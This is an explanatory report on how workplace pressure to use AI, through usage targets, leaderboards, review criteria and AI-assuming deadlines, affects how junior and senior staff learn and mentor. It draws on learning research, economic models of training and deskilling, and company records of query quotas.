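# How Pressure to Use AI at Work Affects Mentorship and Learning

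## How people learn a job, and where AI pressure enters

Pressure to use AI at work is any arrangement that holds staff accountable for how much they use AI, or that assigns them work on the assumption that they will use it. The AI is usually an assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions, writes code or text, or carries out tasks for a worker. Employers have an understandable reason to apply this pressure. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Less Is More* that access alone does not produce use, because workers prefer their routines, resent the time it takes to learn a new tool, or fear that they will lose their jobs if they show what AI can do. A requirement may get them past this initial reluctance.

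Pressure to use AI at work may also harm learning. Junior staff who hand their work to an AI assistant may never come to understand it, and the senior colleagues who would have taught them may lose the time to teach, or lose some of their own skill. No study appears to have followed that whole sequence in a single workplace, so this report pieces the evidence together, starting with how people learn a job when nobody is hurrying them.

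### Learning by taking part

The best-known account of how people learn a job is *Situated Learning*, by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger (1991). They argued that newcomers learn a trade by doing some of the work alongside people who do all of it, and gradually taking on the rest. They called this "legitimate peripheral participation". "Legitimate" means that newcomers have an accepted place in the real work, and "peripheral" means that they begin with a small part of it.

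One of their cases is the tailors' shops of the Vai and Gola people in West Africa, where an apprenticeship lasted about five years. Apprentices started at the end of the process, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Later they sewed the pieces together, and only then learned to cut the cloth. They also moved up from hats and children's drawers to a formal suit. This order kept serious failures rare and helped apprentices understand each step, because somebody who has sewn trousers together can see why the pieces are shaped as they are. Throughout, they could watch masters and older apprentices make entire garments.

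People learn a job partly by doing increasingly difficult tasks and watching experts work, and partly by getting stuck. In *Learning Versus Performance*, the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments on memory and physical skills and concluded that people often learn the most under the conditions in which they make the most errors during practice. But according to *Contemporary pedagogy?*, an article on teaching practice, difficulty helps only when the learner knows enough to manage it. A new employee who stares at an error message for two days is probably wasting that time. Being able to ask colleagues questions matters so much because a good answer gives the learner enough help to continue while leaving some of the problem for them to work out.

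People also learn through review, in which someone more experienced reads their work before it goes out. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open source software projects. They write that mentoring in these projects happens during review, when mentors read the code to judge what the newcomer understands and newcomers learn from the comments. This kind of mentorship aims to improve what the learner can do later as well as to finish the task.

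Workplaces can disrupt this kind of learning without meaning to. *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (Lave, 1991) describes a 1972 study of apprentice butchers in American supermarkets. The manager put them where they were most useful to him, at the meat-wrapping machine, which was in a different room from the qualified butchers who cut the meat. Some apprentices did little but wrap for years. In the longer extract that Lave and Wenger print, one admits to being scared of going into the back room because everyone there knew so much. The manager was not opposed to training, but he had a margin to protect, and a butcher who stopped to teach raised the cost of selling meat in the short run. A single study of this type can't show how common the problem was, but it does establish that pressure to produce can cut learners off from the work they came to learn, even without AI.

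### What a manager can see

The butchers' manager could count wrapped trays but had no comparable way to measure what an apprentice knew. In this report, performance means what a worker produces with all available help, including AI, and competence means what the worker can do, explain and check without AI.

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before AI assistants existed. Soderstrom and Bjork use "performance" for what an observer can measure during or straight after practice, and "learning" for lasting change that carries over to new situations. People who perform better in practice have not always learned more. In a 1969 experiment they describe, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. The group with long rests climbed more rungs during training, but the other group had caught up by a later test. A trainer who judged by the training sessions would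 have thought the rested group had learned more.

At ten in the morning, a manager might ask a developer in her second month at the company to fix a failing test by the afternoon. A test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. This one checks that an order placed late on 31 March appears in the March sales report, but the order keeps appearing in April's.

Suppose she traces the cause. She reproduces the failure on her own machine and suspects the filter that sorts orders by month, but finds nothing wrong with it. She prints the stored order and sees that it is dated 1 April at 3 a.m. She asks a colleague, who tells her that the database stores every time in a single world standard, several hours ahead of local time. She adds a conversion to local time. The colleague who reviews her change asks whether the refunds report has the same fault, and by half past three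 she has found that it does.

Or suppose she pastes the error into an AI assistant, which returns one changed line. She runs the test, it passes, and she submits the change at twenty past ten. The reviewer sees a short, sensible change with a passing test and approves it.

The fix to the sales report may be identical on both mornings. To her manager, who sees a closed task and the time it took, the second morning looks better. The difference is in whether, the following week, she could find the next date fault, tell an accountant why March came out low, or notice that the assistant's next fix is wrong. Her manager could find out only by asking her or by watching her work without the tool. She may not know either. Soderstrom and Bjork also report that learners often take smooth performance as proof that they have learned.

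Managers have begun to notice that they cannot see this. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a survey in which 63 per cent of business leaders in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. monday.com, which sells a platform for organising work, sponsored the survey, and the results record managers' impressions. But the difficulty is real, and the example above shows how it arises.

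Some skills don't matter if AI will always be available to do the work. The trade school that Lave and Wenger's butchers attended still taught them to sharpen knives, though a company now delivered sharp ones to the shops, and few people would mourn that skill. The case for competence without AI is strongest where someone has to judge the AI's output, because a person who could not have found the cause of a fault is badly placed to tell a real repair from a change that merely makes the test pass. How much of a job is like knife-sharpening and how much requires this kind of judgment is an open question, and the answer surely varies between jobs.

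### Four forms of pressure

Employers apply the pressure in four main ways, and these do not all bear on learning alike.

A **usage target** is a required or rewarded amount of AI use. Gong and colleagues studied a medical-device company that told roughly 5,000 employees to each send its internal assistant at least 200 queries a month. Other employers count tokens (the units of text a model processes), logins or days of use.

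A **leaderboard** ranks people by the same sort of count. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes one at Meta that covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". An employee built it independently and took it down two days after the press found out. Amazon had one too, and told staff that token counts would not affect their reviews. But *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees told the Financial Times they feared managers were watching. Some ran the tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. This is gaming, which means raising a measured number without doing what the number was meant to measure. Gaming measures of AI use is called tokenmaxxing.

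A **criterion in a performance review** ties AI use more directly to pay and promotion. Meta's head of personnel announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026. By contrast, the language-learning company Duolingo dropped the idea of forcing AI on work it did not suit after employees asked whether the company wanted AI for AI's sake, according to its chief executive, Luis von Ahn (Fortune, 2026).

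The last form is a **deadline that assumes AI**, where the date or workload is only realistic if people use the tool, even if nobody mentions it. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, Stoller (2026) found that bonuses at the security company Mimecast depend partly on company-wide targets that do not formally require AI. A vice-president there called the targets "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around it. Those targets are yearly, but an afternoon deadline can create the same pressure. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, argues that many junior developers start work with unfamiliar tools, delivery dates they do not control and an expectation that AI will make them faster. This is a reasoned guess about the workplace, based on what the study found among students.

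Employees can dodge usage counts more easily than deadlines. Someone required to make 200 AI queries can send fifty pointless ones and keep doing the real work by hand, which wastes time but doesn't affect learning. A developer who must get a failing test to pass by the afternoon can't get around the requirement that way, and the deadline takes away the time they would have spent looking for the cause. Amazon changed its policy in guidelines of 27 October 2026, telling engineers that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, while insisting that AI would stay at the centre of software engineering, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* (2026). If employers drop the counts but keep schedules that assume AI use, the pressure that matters most for learning remains.

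### From pressure to competence

The claim that pressure harms learning is really three claims in a chain:

1. Pressure changes the kind of AI use.
2. The kind of use changes the practice and feedback that people get.
3. Practice and feedback change competence.

Experiments have compared the two kinds of AI use that matter most: delegating use, in which the worker asks for the finished answer and passes it on, and engaged use, in which the worker asks for explanations or hints and does the reasoning. The important difference is which parts of the thinking the worker does, and the choice of tool does not determine that. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that a person can click passively through an assistant that gives only hints, or carefully check the output of one that gives full answers.

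Pressure to use AI may leave learning unharmed, because any step in this chain can fail. Staff may game a usage target without changing how they work. A hurried developer may still ask the assistant why the date was wrong. The lost practice may have been unnecessary. Pressure can also help people learn, if a target pushes a reluctant employee to try an assistant that explains things well and answers as many questions as they ask.

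Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. A mathematical model can show that a link follows from stated assumptions, for instance that workers have limited time and employers reward only what they can measure, but not that a given office fits those assumptions. Company records can show what happened to queries or sales when a target changed, on a large scale and with real stakes, but they cover only performance. Experimenters can measure competence by taking the tool away and testing people, usually a few dozen to about a thousand of them, mostly students or novices. In Fan's notation they are measuring ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards, including some time later and on new problems. Unless the experimenter assigns the kind of help, people who choose engaged use may simply be keener learners.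 Interviews are good for learning the order of events and people's reasons, including reasons nobody had thought to measure, but they are poor at measuring amounts and depend on who is interviewed. Xing and colleagues interviewed 15 mentors and administrators and no mentees, so what they report about mentees' learning is what mentors believe about it.

### Why senior staff are part of the question

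These problems affect experienced workers as well as young ones. A senior engineer who has to use an unfamiliar programming library is a learner again until they know it. Fan accordingly uses "still learning" to describe a person in one subject rather than a type of person. Senior staff also face pressure to use AI. On an internal token leaderboard at Microsoft, some of the company's most senior engineers ranked in the top five, though people at that level had generally written little code before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Some of that use is surely curiosity, and some of it may be people learning a new way to work. Senior staff also have more to lose, because they already have skills that could weaken with disuse, a loss usually called deskilling.

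Senior staff also teach, so pressure on them to use AI affects juniors who have no AI target of their own. In the survey that AsiaOne reports, half of the Singapore leaders said they now spend more time reviewing and guiding their teams' work, and 44 per cent said AI had lengthened their hours. Mentors told Xing and colleagues that review often means checking rather than teaching. They can no longer tell from working code whether its author understands it, so they spend the time finding out.

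Workplaces also need to train their future teachers. Lave and Wenger draw on a study of quartermasters, the sailors who plot a US Navy ship's position. When a ship nears harbour, six people share the job, and novices work through the six posts in order, beginning with the depth readings and the bearings. The person who plots the position on the chart has therefore already done the jobs that feed into it, which helps the team catch and correct its mistakes. If junior staff now hand their early tasks to an AI assistant, they may lack that background when they reach senior posts and have to check the work.

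## Models of why measured work crowds out learning

A manager with an AI target or a tight deadline can give up training a day at a time, as the supermarket manager did with his apprentice butchers. Economists and management researchers have modelled how reasonable people come to do this, but some of their assumptions look doubtful when an AI assistant does part of the work.

### Paying for one task out of two

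In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage when economic theory seemed to favour paying for results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes people work harder but draws their attention away from the rest. If a teacher's pay depends on her pupils' test scores, she has a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

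A small version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A developer splits her effort between measured work, *a*, and learning, *l*. Each unit of measured work brings her a reward *b*, which can stand for a bonus, a better ranking or the relief of meeting a deadline. Her employer pays nothing for learning, but she values it herself at *v*·ln(*l*), where the logarithm means that each extra hour of learning is worth a little less to her than the one before. Effort of either kind tires her, at a cost of (*a* + *l*)²/2. She chooses *a* and *l* to make this total as large as possible:

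*b*·*a* + *v*·ln(*l*) − (*a* + *l*)²/2

One more unit of either activity costs her *a* + *l*. She therefore adds measured work until *b* = *a* + *l*, and adds learning until *v*/*l* = *a* + *l*. Together these give *l* = *v*/*b*, as long as *b* is large enough for her to do any measured work, which means above 2 when *v* is 4. With *v* and *b* both at 4, she does 1 unit of learning and 3 of measured work. If her employer doubles *b* to 8, learning falls to 0.5 and measured work rises to 7.5.

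Nobody has told the worker to learn less, and she values learning as much as before. But each hour she spends on it now means giving up twice as much reward. Her manager sees her measured work more than double and has no reason to check whether she is learning less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that an employer can do best by offering no bonus. In their example, a customer can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that attention to one part comes at the expense of the other, and that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the customer asks. Under those conditions, even a small payment for punctuality does harm. More generally, an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards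 for competing tasks, but only the second is possible if nobody can measure the task.

The result for the developer no longer holds if her employer can also reward learning. If each unit of learning earns her a payment *c*, she chooses *l* = *v*/(*b* − *c*), so with *b* at 8, a payment of 4 brings learning back to 1. But a manager who could not tell the two repairs to the sales report apart would have to reward a stand-in for learning, such as courses completed, which staff can also game.

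It can also fail if the measured work teaches. If a unit of measured work teaches the developer half as much as a unit of deliberate learning, doubling *b* from 4 to 8 raises her total learning from about 2.4 to 4.2, even though she sets aside no time for deliberate learning. If measured work taught only about a tenth as much, her total learning would stay roughly the same. This seriously weakens any claim that pressure must harm learning. However, the extra learning comes entirely from working longer. If her hours are fixed, a bigger reward for measured work can't raise her learning unless an hour of that work teaches more than an hour of deliberate learning. And if she meets the target by delegating to an assistant, the measured work may teach her very little.

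Gong and colleagues cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to explain how staff gamed the 200-query rule, but the model fits deadlines better because pointless queries take little time away from learning.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and to pay for results only in the first. This might work for mentors, since a company could give some senior staff teaching duties and no output target. It works badly for juniors, because if people learn a job by doing it, as Lave and Wenger argued, a junior's learning can't be separated from the work and given to someone else.

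### The capability trap

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who makes a single choice, but competence builds up and fades over months, and this delay creates a different problem. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen in-depth case studies, in industries from cars to chemicals, to explain why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that have worked elsewhere.

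Repenning and Sterman treat an organisation's capability as a stock that improvement work slowly builds up and neglect slowly runs down. A team that falls behind its target can work longer or improve how it works. Once it can't work any longer, it makes time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once because capability has not yet had time to fall, an interval they call a grace period. When capability does fall, the team is further behind than before and skips still more, a cycle they call the capability trap. The reactive work of security teams looks much the same, since they may deal with alerts all day and never get to the causes.

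These numbers are again illustrative. Let *K* be a team's competence, with 1 as today's level, and let *h* be the hours each person spends learning in a 40-hour week. Competence fades by 2 per cent a week and each hour of learning adds 0.004, so next week's *K* is 0.98*K* + 0.004*h*. Weekly output is *K*(40 − *h*). With five hours of learning a week, competence stays at 1 and output at 35. Then a run of deadlines cuts learning to two hours.

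| Weeks since the cut | Competence | Output that week | Running total, compared with keeping five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 38.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.92 | just under 35 | +12 |
| 13 | 0.86 | 32.7 | +6 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 28.7 | −49 |
| 52 | 0.61 | 23.2 | −288 |
| Long run | 0.40 | 15.2 | keeps falling |

A manager who reviews the decision after one quarter finds that the team has produced 461 units instead of 455 and reasonably concludes that the cut worked. By then, weekly output has been below its old level for more than a month, but the cumulative gain does not become a loss until week 16.

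If the manager reverses the decision after a year and restores the five hours, output drops at once from about 23 to 21, because people are working fewer hours at the same low competence. Output then takes about eight weeks to get back above 23. Repenning and Sterman saw companies reach this point, decide that the improvement method didn't work, and look for another one.

They also explain why experience doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose a manager pressures a team to work six more productive hours per person each week. People get two of those hours by giving up breaks and web browsing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and credits all of it to effort, overestimating the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the obvious explanation is that people are slacking again. An AI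 assistant makes the cause harder to identify, because a manager may credit the tool with output that came from cutting time for learning.

The table exaggerates the benefit of learning time because its formula assumes that every hour of learning adds as much competence as the last, while in practice returns diminish. Taken literally, the formula gives the highest long-run output when people spend 20 hours a week learning, which is absurd for most jobs. It also assumes that people learn nothing during the 38 working hours, though they learn much of a job by doing it. In ordinary work, a cut in learning time should therefore do less damage than the table suggests. But if the same deadlines lead people to delegate their work to an assistant, they stop learning from that work too, and the team loses far more than three hours of learning a week.

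Repenning and Sterman's evidence comes from interviews, observation and company records, and their simulation describes a hypothetical process. They use "capability" to mean the capability of a whole process, including its machines and documents, which may decline at a different rate from a person's competence. *The Capability Trap*, by other researchers, stretches the idea to cover American health care and the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, and an explanation that fits so many failures is hard to prove wrong.

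Repenning and Sterman's managers misread what is happening, but Caosun and Aral (2026) find in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a well-informed manager can fall into the trap. In their model, a worker's skill settles in proportion to the share of work she does without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up with half of her potential skill. The person who decides how much AI she uses knows this and weighs the early gain against the later loss.

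If a tool is moderately useful and helps novices and experts equally, the best plan is to use AI for an eighth of the work, given the settings that Caosun and Aral use for one of their graphs. Output jumps by 11 per cent and later settles nearly 2 per cent below where it started. If the decision-maker discounts the future three times as heavily, the best plan is to use AI for a quarter of the work, and output jumps by 19 per cent and later settles 6 per cent below its starting point.

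A worker might knowingly accept the smaller loss, since the gain comes first. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where one person makes the choice and another bears the loss, such as a manager judged on quarterly output and a worker with thirty years of career ahead. In their model, if the part of the tool's benefit that doesn't depend on skill is large enough, output ends up higher than it would have been without AI, even though the worker's skill is lower. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance also lowers skill in the long run, but output falls only when the loss from deskilling outweighs what the AI adds.

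### When simple work no longer pays for training

These models describe people who already have jobs, but AI may also weaken an employer's reason to take on learners. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm will not pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker away. Trainees therefore have to cover the cost themselves, and since they rarely have money, they do so through their work. Luis Garicano gives an example in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*: a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. If an AI assistant reviews the contracts, the associate can no longer cover the cost of training that way.

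Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. With AI, a trainee must know more to be useful, because they have to outperform the AI, but a fully trained person also produces more than before. They prove that training remains at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained worker produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

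A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose a firm has knowledge worth *X* a year to anyone who holds all of it, and teaches it gradually over *T* years to a trainee who works unpaid until the end. He can leave at any moment and earn from what he knows so far. He stays only if the rest is worth waiting for, so at time *t* his knowledge can be worth at most *X*·e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)), where *r* is the interest rate. The firm keeps what he produces during training, which is worth *X*·*T*·e^(−*rT*) in today's money. This is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*, or ten years at an interest rate of 10 per cent, and the trainee then starts with knowledge worth *X*/e. The firm teaches him that much on the first day, so AI that can do only the tasks this initial knowledge covers doesn't reduce what the firm can trade for his work. AI that can do more leaves the firm with less knowledge to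 trade, and the training gets shorter.

In a hypothetical case where the novice who just outperforms AI produces 100 and the expert 300, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship is guaranteed. If better AI raises those figures to 150 and 360, the ratio falls to 2.4 and the apprenticeship is no longer guaranteed, although everyone is more productive. Firms may still train people when the ratio is below the threshold. Rayo, interviewed for Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

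Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts and are too poor to pay for this except by accepting low wages. Firms in the model therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for society, and today's experts gain at the expense of the next generation.

Ide estimates that automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower long-run American growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 per cent would lower it by about 0.35. The larger slowdown would cancel a one-off gain of 7 per cent within 20 years. He calls this a rough exercise, not a forecast, and the figures are sensitive to their inputs. For example, a different assumption about how much experts differ in skill cuts the 0.35 to less than 0.1. He also leaves out what juniors learn from one another and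 any new junior jobs that firms might create.

Ide's treatment of AI assistants is more relevant to people already in work. He assumes that a novice who watches an expert consult an AI learns only to consult the AI, because neither of them can see its reasoning. Novices who expect to have the tool later also have less reason to learn now. Both effects vanish if people can learn from the tool's explanations, so much depends on how good those explanations are and how people use the tool.

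Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, reach a less pessimistic result. In their model, managers can use the technology to create new tasks as well as to automate old ones. When people can learn a great deal on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper technology helps skilled managers create more entry-level work, and people learn faster. In the other, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, it removes the work that people learn from. Firms earn about the same profit in both states, so they may not notice the difference, and workers bear nearly all of the loss.

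The evidence on whether firms are withdrawing training is indirect. In an experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers read about entry-level tasks that were either standardised or required judgement. Their willingness to use AI in place of another junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks required judgement. This fits Garicano and Rayo's view that juniors keep their value where the work is beyond what AI can do alone. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior engineers described using AI for work they used to give juniors, though one of the six said that juniors at his company still did similar work. Pressure on senior staff to use AI would presumably encourage this shift, since routine tasks are the easiest to give to AI.

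Hiring data can't settle the question. Ide cites research finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent after generative AI arrived. But such records may include neither training nor later careers, a limitation that *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes in its own data.

Counting only completed tasks could also mislead a company into thinking its juniors are getting better. In a simulation in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), juniors with AI take over tasks that seniors used to do, while the juniors' average skill falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035.

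### If the skills no longer matter

These losses matter only if the competence is worth having. Suppose that only a share *s* of the team's output in the capability-trap example depends on competence, and that AI does the rest equally well whoever uses it. Cutting learning from five hours to two still raises output from 35 to 38 immediately, but long-run output becomes 38(1 − 0.6*s*). That is 26.6 if *s* is a half, and 35.7, still higher than before the cut, if *s* is a tenth. Cutting learning permanently raises output if *s* is below about 13 per cent.

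The 13 per cent is only as reliable as the invented figures behind it. If competence fell to 0.7 instead of 0.4, the break-even point would be about 26 per cent. In both cases, cutting learning can make sense for a company before AI does all the work, but it can also go badly wrong when AI does most of it.

History offers some support for a low *s*. People have worried about lost skills since Plato objected to writing, and hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made people stupider. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. AI is also doing a growing share of skilled work. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that Waymo's driverless cars crash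 less often than human drivers. A company that spends five years training someone to do what AI will soon do better has wasted the time. Its own staff may be speeding up AI's progress, because in the simulation in *The Capability Transfer*, seniors who use AI on specialised tasks help the tool acquire their know-how.

However, the calculator comparison is imperfect because a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a developer can paste in an error message and get back a finished fix. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as an open question whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

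The share of code that AI writes isn't a measure of *s* either. Engineers at Google approve the code, and unless that approval is a formality, the company relies on their competence. Waymo's cars contact a human specialist when they meet an ambiguous road. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A very capable system that occasionally fails still needs somebody who can take over. The cases left to that person may also be worth more than average. If AI handles 95 per cent of a team's tasks but the other 5 per cent account for a quarter of the value, *s* is about 25 per cent, and long-run output in the example falls to 32.3.

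Current results may also make *s* look lower than it is. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. If so, a company that measures how well its staff perform with AI is partly measuring the results of training it no longer provides.

Nobody seems to have measured *s* for any real job, and it surely varies between tasks within a job. Caosun and Aral contrast drafting reports from a template, where a senior partner gets little more out of AI than a first-year associate, with advising a client on strategy, where the benefit depends mostly on knowing what to ask. For people whose job is to approve an AI system's work, *s* is probably well above 13 per cent in late 2026. It is much harder to say whether that will still be true in 2036, when today's juniors will be the seniors.

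Training too little is harder to undo than training too much. A company that trains people in skills they turn out not to need loses some hours of output each week until it stops. If it instead stops training and then finds that AI still needs supervision, it has to rebuild competence slowly and may have few people left who can teach. Ide describes a version of this problem for a whole economy, in which AI improves quickly enough to discourage people from learning and then levels off.

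## Company records of what usage and output targets produce

If people respond to rewards as the multitask model assumes, an employer who counts AI queries will get more queries, useful or not. Researchers checked this in the logs of a company that changed its target partway through the period they cover. A second company's records cover an output target, which works more like the deadlines that take away time for learning.

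### Two hundred queries a month

Gong and colleagues studied a medical-device company that employs around 9,000 people across China. In March 2025 it gave the roughly 5,000 who work outside production, such as salespeople, engineers and office staff, an assistant built on a DeepSeek language model. The company had trained the model further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use the assistant to put together a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8 per cent of staff had sent it a query by the end of the month.

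On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered employees to send at least 200 queries a month. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the same company, adds that anyone who sent fewer than 180 got a formal warning the first time. Those who repeatedly fell short were fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The order got many people to try the tool. By the end of April 46 per cent of staff had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had. Some might have tried it anyway, but the order reached every branch on the same day, so there is no group without a target to compare them with. Four in ten had still never sent a query after three months, so the company can't have enforced the fine very strictly.

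Those who did use it mostly did what the rule required and stopped. Active users made exactly 200 queries in 12 per cent of the monthly records, and no more than 220 in 95 per cent. Each working day accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries early in the month, but 7 to 8 per cent in the last few days, as people hurried to reach the required number.

Gong and colleagues also examined the text of employees' queries, which is rare in research on gaming. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same person had sent earlier that month or if it was unrelated to work. A language model judged whether queries were related to work, and its labels closely matched those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. Under the 200-query rule, 31 per cent of queries were low quality. The true share of gaming is probably higher, because a pointless question about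 a company product would not have been counted if the employee changed one word before sending it again.

### What happened when the target fell

Branches complained that producing 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100. It announced the cut in a memo, not a formal notice, and local personnel departments interpreted the memo differently. Nineteen branches switched that month and eight more later in the year, but fifteen were still enforcing 200 in December. The assistant's screen showed each person's running total but not the target, so staff depended on their branch to tell them what it was.

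This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a branch that switches in July go from 110 queries a month to 75, while people in a branch that keeps the old target go from 105 to 100. July may simply be a quiet month, and the second branch shows how much of the fall that explains. The first branch fell by 35 and the second by 5, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 30. Gong and colleagues did the same for 42 branches and ten months at once, with the equation

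*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β·*LowerTarget*ⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

*Y* is the number of queries that employee *i* in branch *j* sends in month *t*. αᵢ covers whatever is constant about that employee, λₜ covers whatever affects the whole company that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *LowerTarget* is 1 if the branch has switched to the lower target of 100 and 0 if not, so β is the effect of switching.

The method assumes that, without the change, staff in both kinds of branch would have followed the same trend. Nobody can check that directly, but some evidence supports it. Use moved in parallel before each switch, and a branch's earlier characteristics did not predict when it would switch. The branches that switched started with somewhat heavier use, 88 queries a month against 67, but with so few branches that gap could be chance.

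Switching cut the average employee's total by about 29 queries a month, or 30 per cent, and 26 of those 29 were low-quality. Work-related queries that were not repeats fell by fewer than three, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The low-quality share of queries dropped from 31 to 18 per cent, and the end-of-month rush eased. Some gaming continued, with 11 per cent of active users now stopping at exactly 100.

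The averages combine two different reactions. Among people who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month, the total fell by about 59, and about 20 of those lost queries were work-related. Everyone else sent as many queries as before, but replaced about 13 low-quality ones with 14 work-related ones. The 200-query rule had therefore produced some work-related use as well as padding among the people it most clearly influenced. The logs do not record what anybody did with the answers, so they cannot show whether the 20 lost work-related queries were worth sending.

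Sales are the only measure of results, and Gong and colleagues had them for just over 500 salespeople. After the switch, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent, with a statistical range of 1 to 14 per cent. Whole branches switched together and there were only eight of them, so the evidence is closer to eight cases than to 500. Leaving out any one branch gives a similar result.

That 7 per cent is hard to explain by the queries alone. If a pointless query takes two minutes, 30 of them take an hour a month, which is less than 1 per cent of working time. Gong and colleagues estimate how each person's sales vary with their queries from month to month. By that estimate, sending 28 fewer low-quality queries goes with a rise in sales of about 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the 7 per cent. Hurrying to fill a quota in the last days of the month may disrupt selling by more than the time it takes, or the branches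 that switched may have improved for some other reason. The case note also reported that high query totals went with lower sales, but in the later, fuller analysis that link is close to zero.

The study doesn't measure learning or competence. Its closest measure divides queries into "asking", for information or advice, and "doing", for a finished piece of output. Before the change, staff in the branches that later switched sent about 80 asking queries a month and 6 doing queries. The lower target cut asking by 31 and raised doing by 3. That doesn't amount to a shift from engaged use to delegation, because much of the lost asking was padding, and a salesperson who asks for a technical answer and forwards it to the customer unread is delegating too. Because people used the tool mainly to look things up, the target had little chance to change how much of the thinking they did themselves. The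 records do support the first step in the argument that pressure affects competence, which is that pressure changes how people use AI. But the change was mainly harmless, as the target got people to waste a little time.

### A requirement nobody could fake

The company never removed its target altogether, so its records can't show whether people would have kept using the tool by choice, but an older experiment does. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu and two colleagues worked with a large Chinese online education company whose sales staff booked trial lessons for children. Staff could let an algorithm choose the teacher, but they did so for only about a fifth of their bookings and tended to save it for the families least likely to buy.

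The experiment began at the end of May 2019 with 171 salespeople. For three weeks, 59 of them had to use the algorithm, 53 could not use it, and 59 could choose. Over the following month, when everybody could choose again, those who had been forced to use the algorithm used it for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings than they otherwise would have. They also used it more for promising customers.

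Cao and colleagues don't think habit explains people's later use of the algorithm. Those whose sales success had improved most during the three weeks used it most afterwards, which looks more like people updating their opinion of the tool. In *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”*, Cao, Hu and colleagues report that one person's use of the algorithm rose by 85 points and another's fell by 42, so some people evidently tried it properly and decided against it.

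The form of the rule probably explains much of the difference from the medical-device company. The group that had to use the algorithm could no longer see the list of teachers and could make a booking only through the algorithm. Each use was therefore a real booking for a real customer, so workers could not pad their usage. The rule also ended after three weeks. A monthly quota of queries neither ties each use to real work nor ends after a few weeks.

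Thirty of the 171 salespeople left during the experiment, but they left at similar rates in all three groups, so the requirement doesn't seem to have driven them out. However, in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, Cao warns that people who feel pressured without understanding why may resist more.

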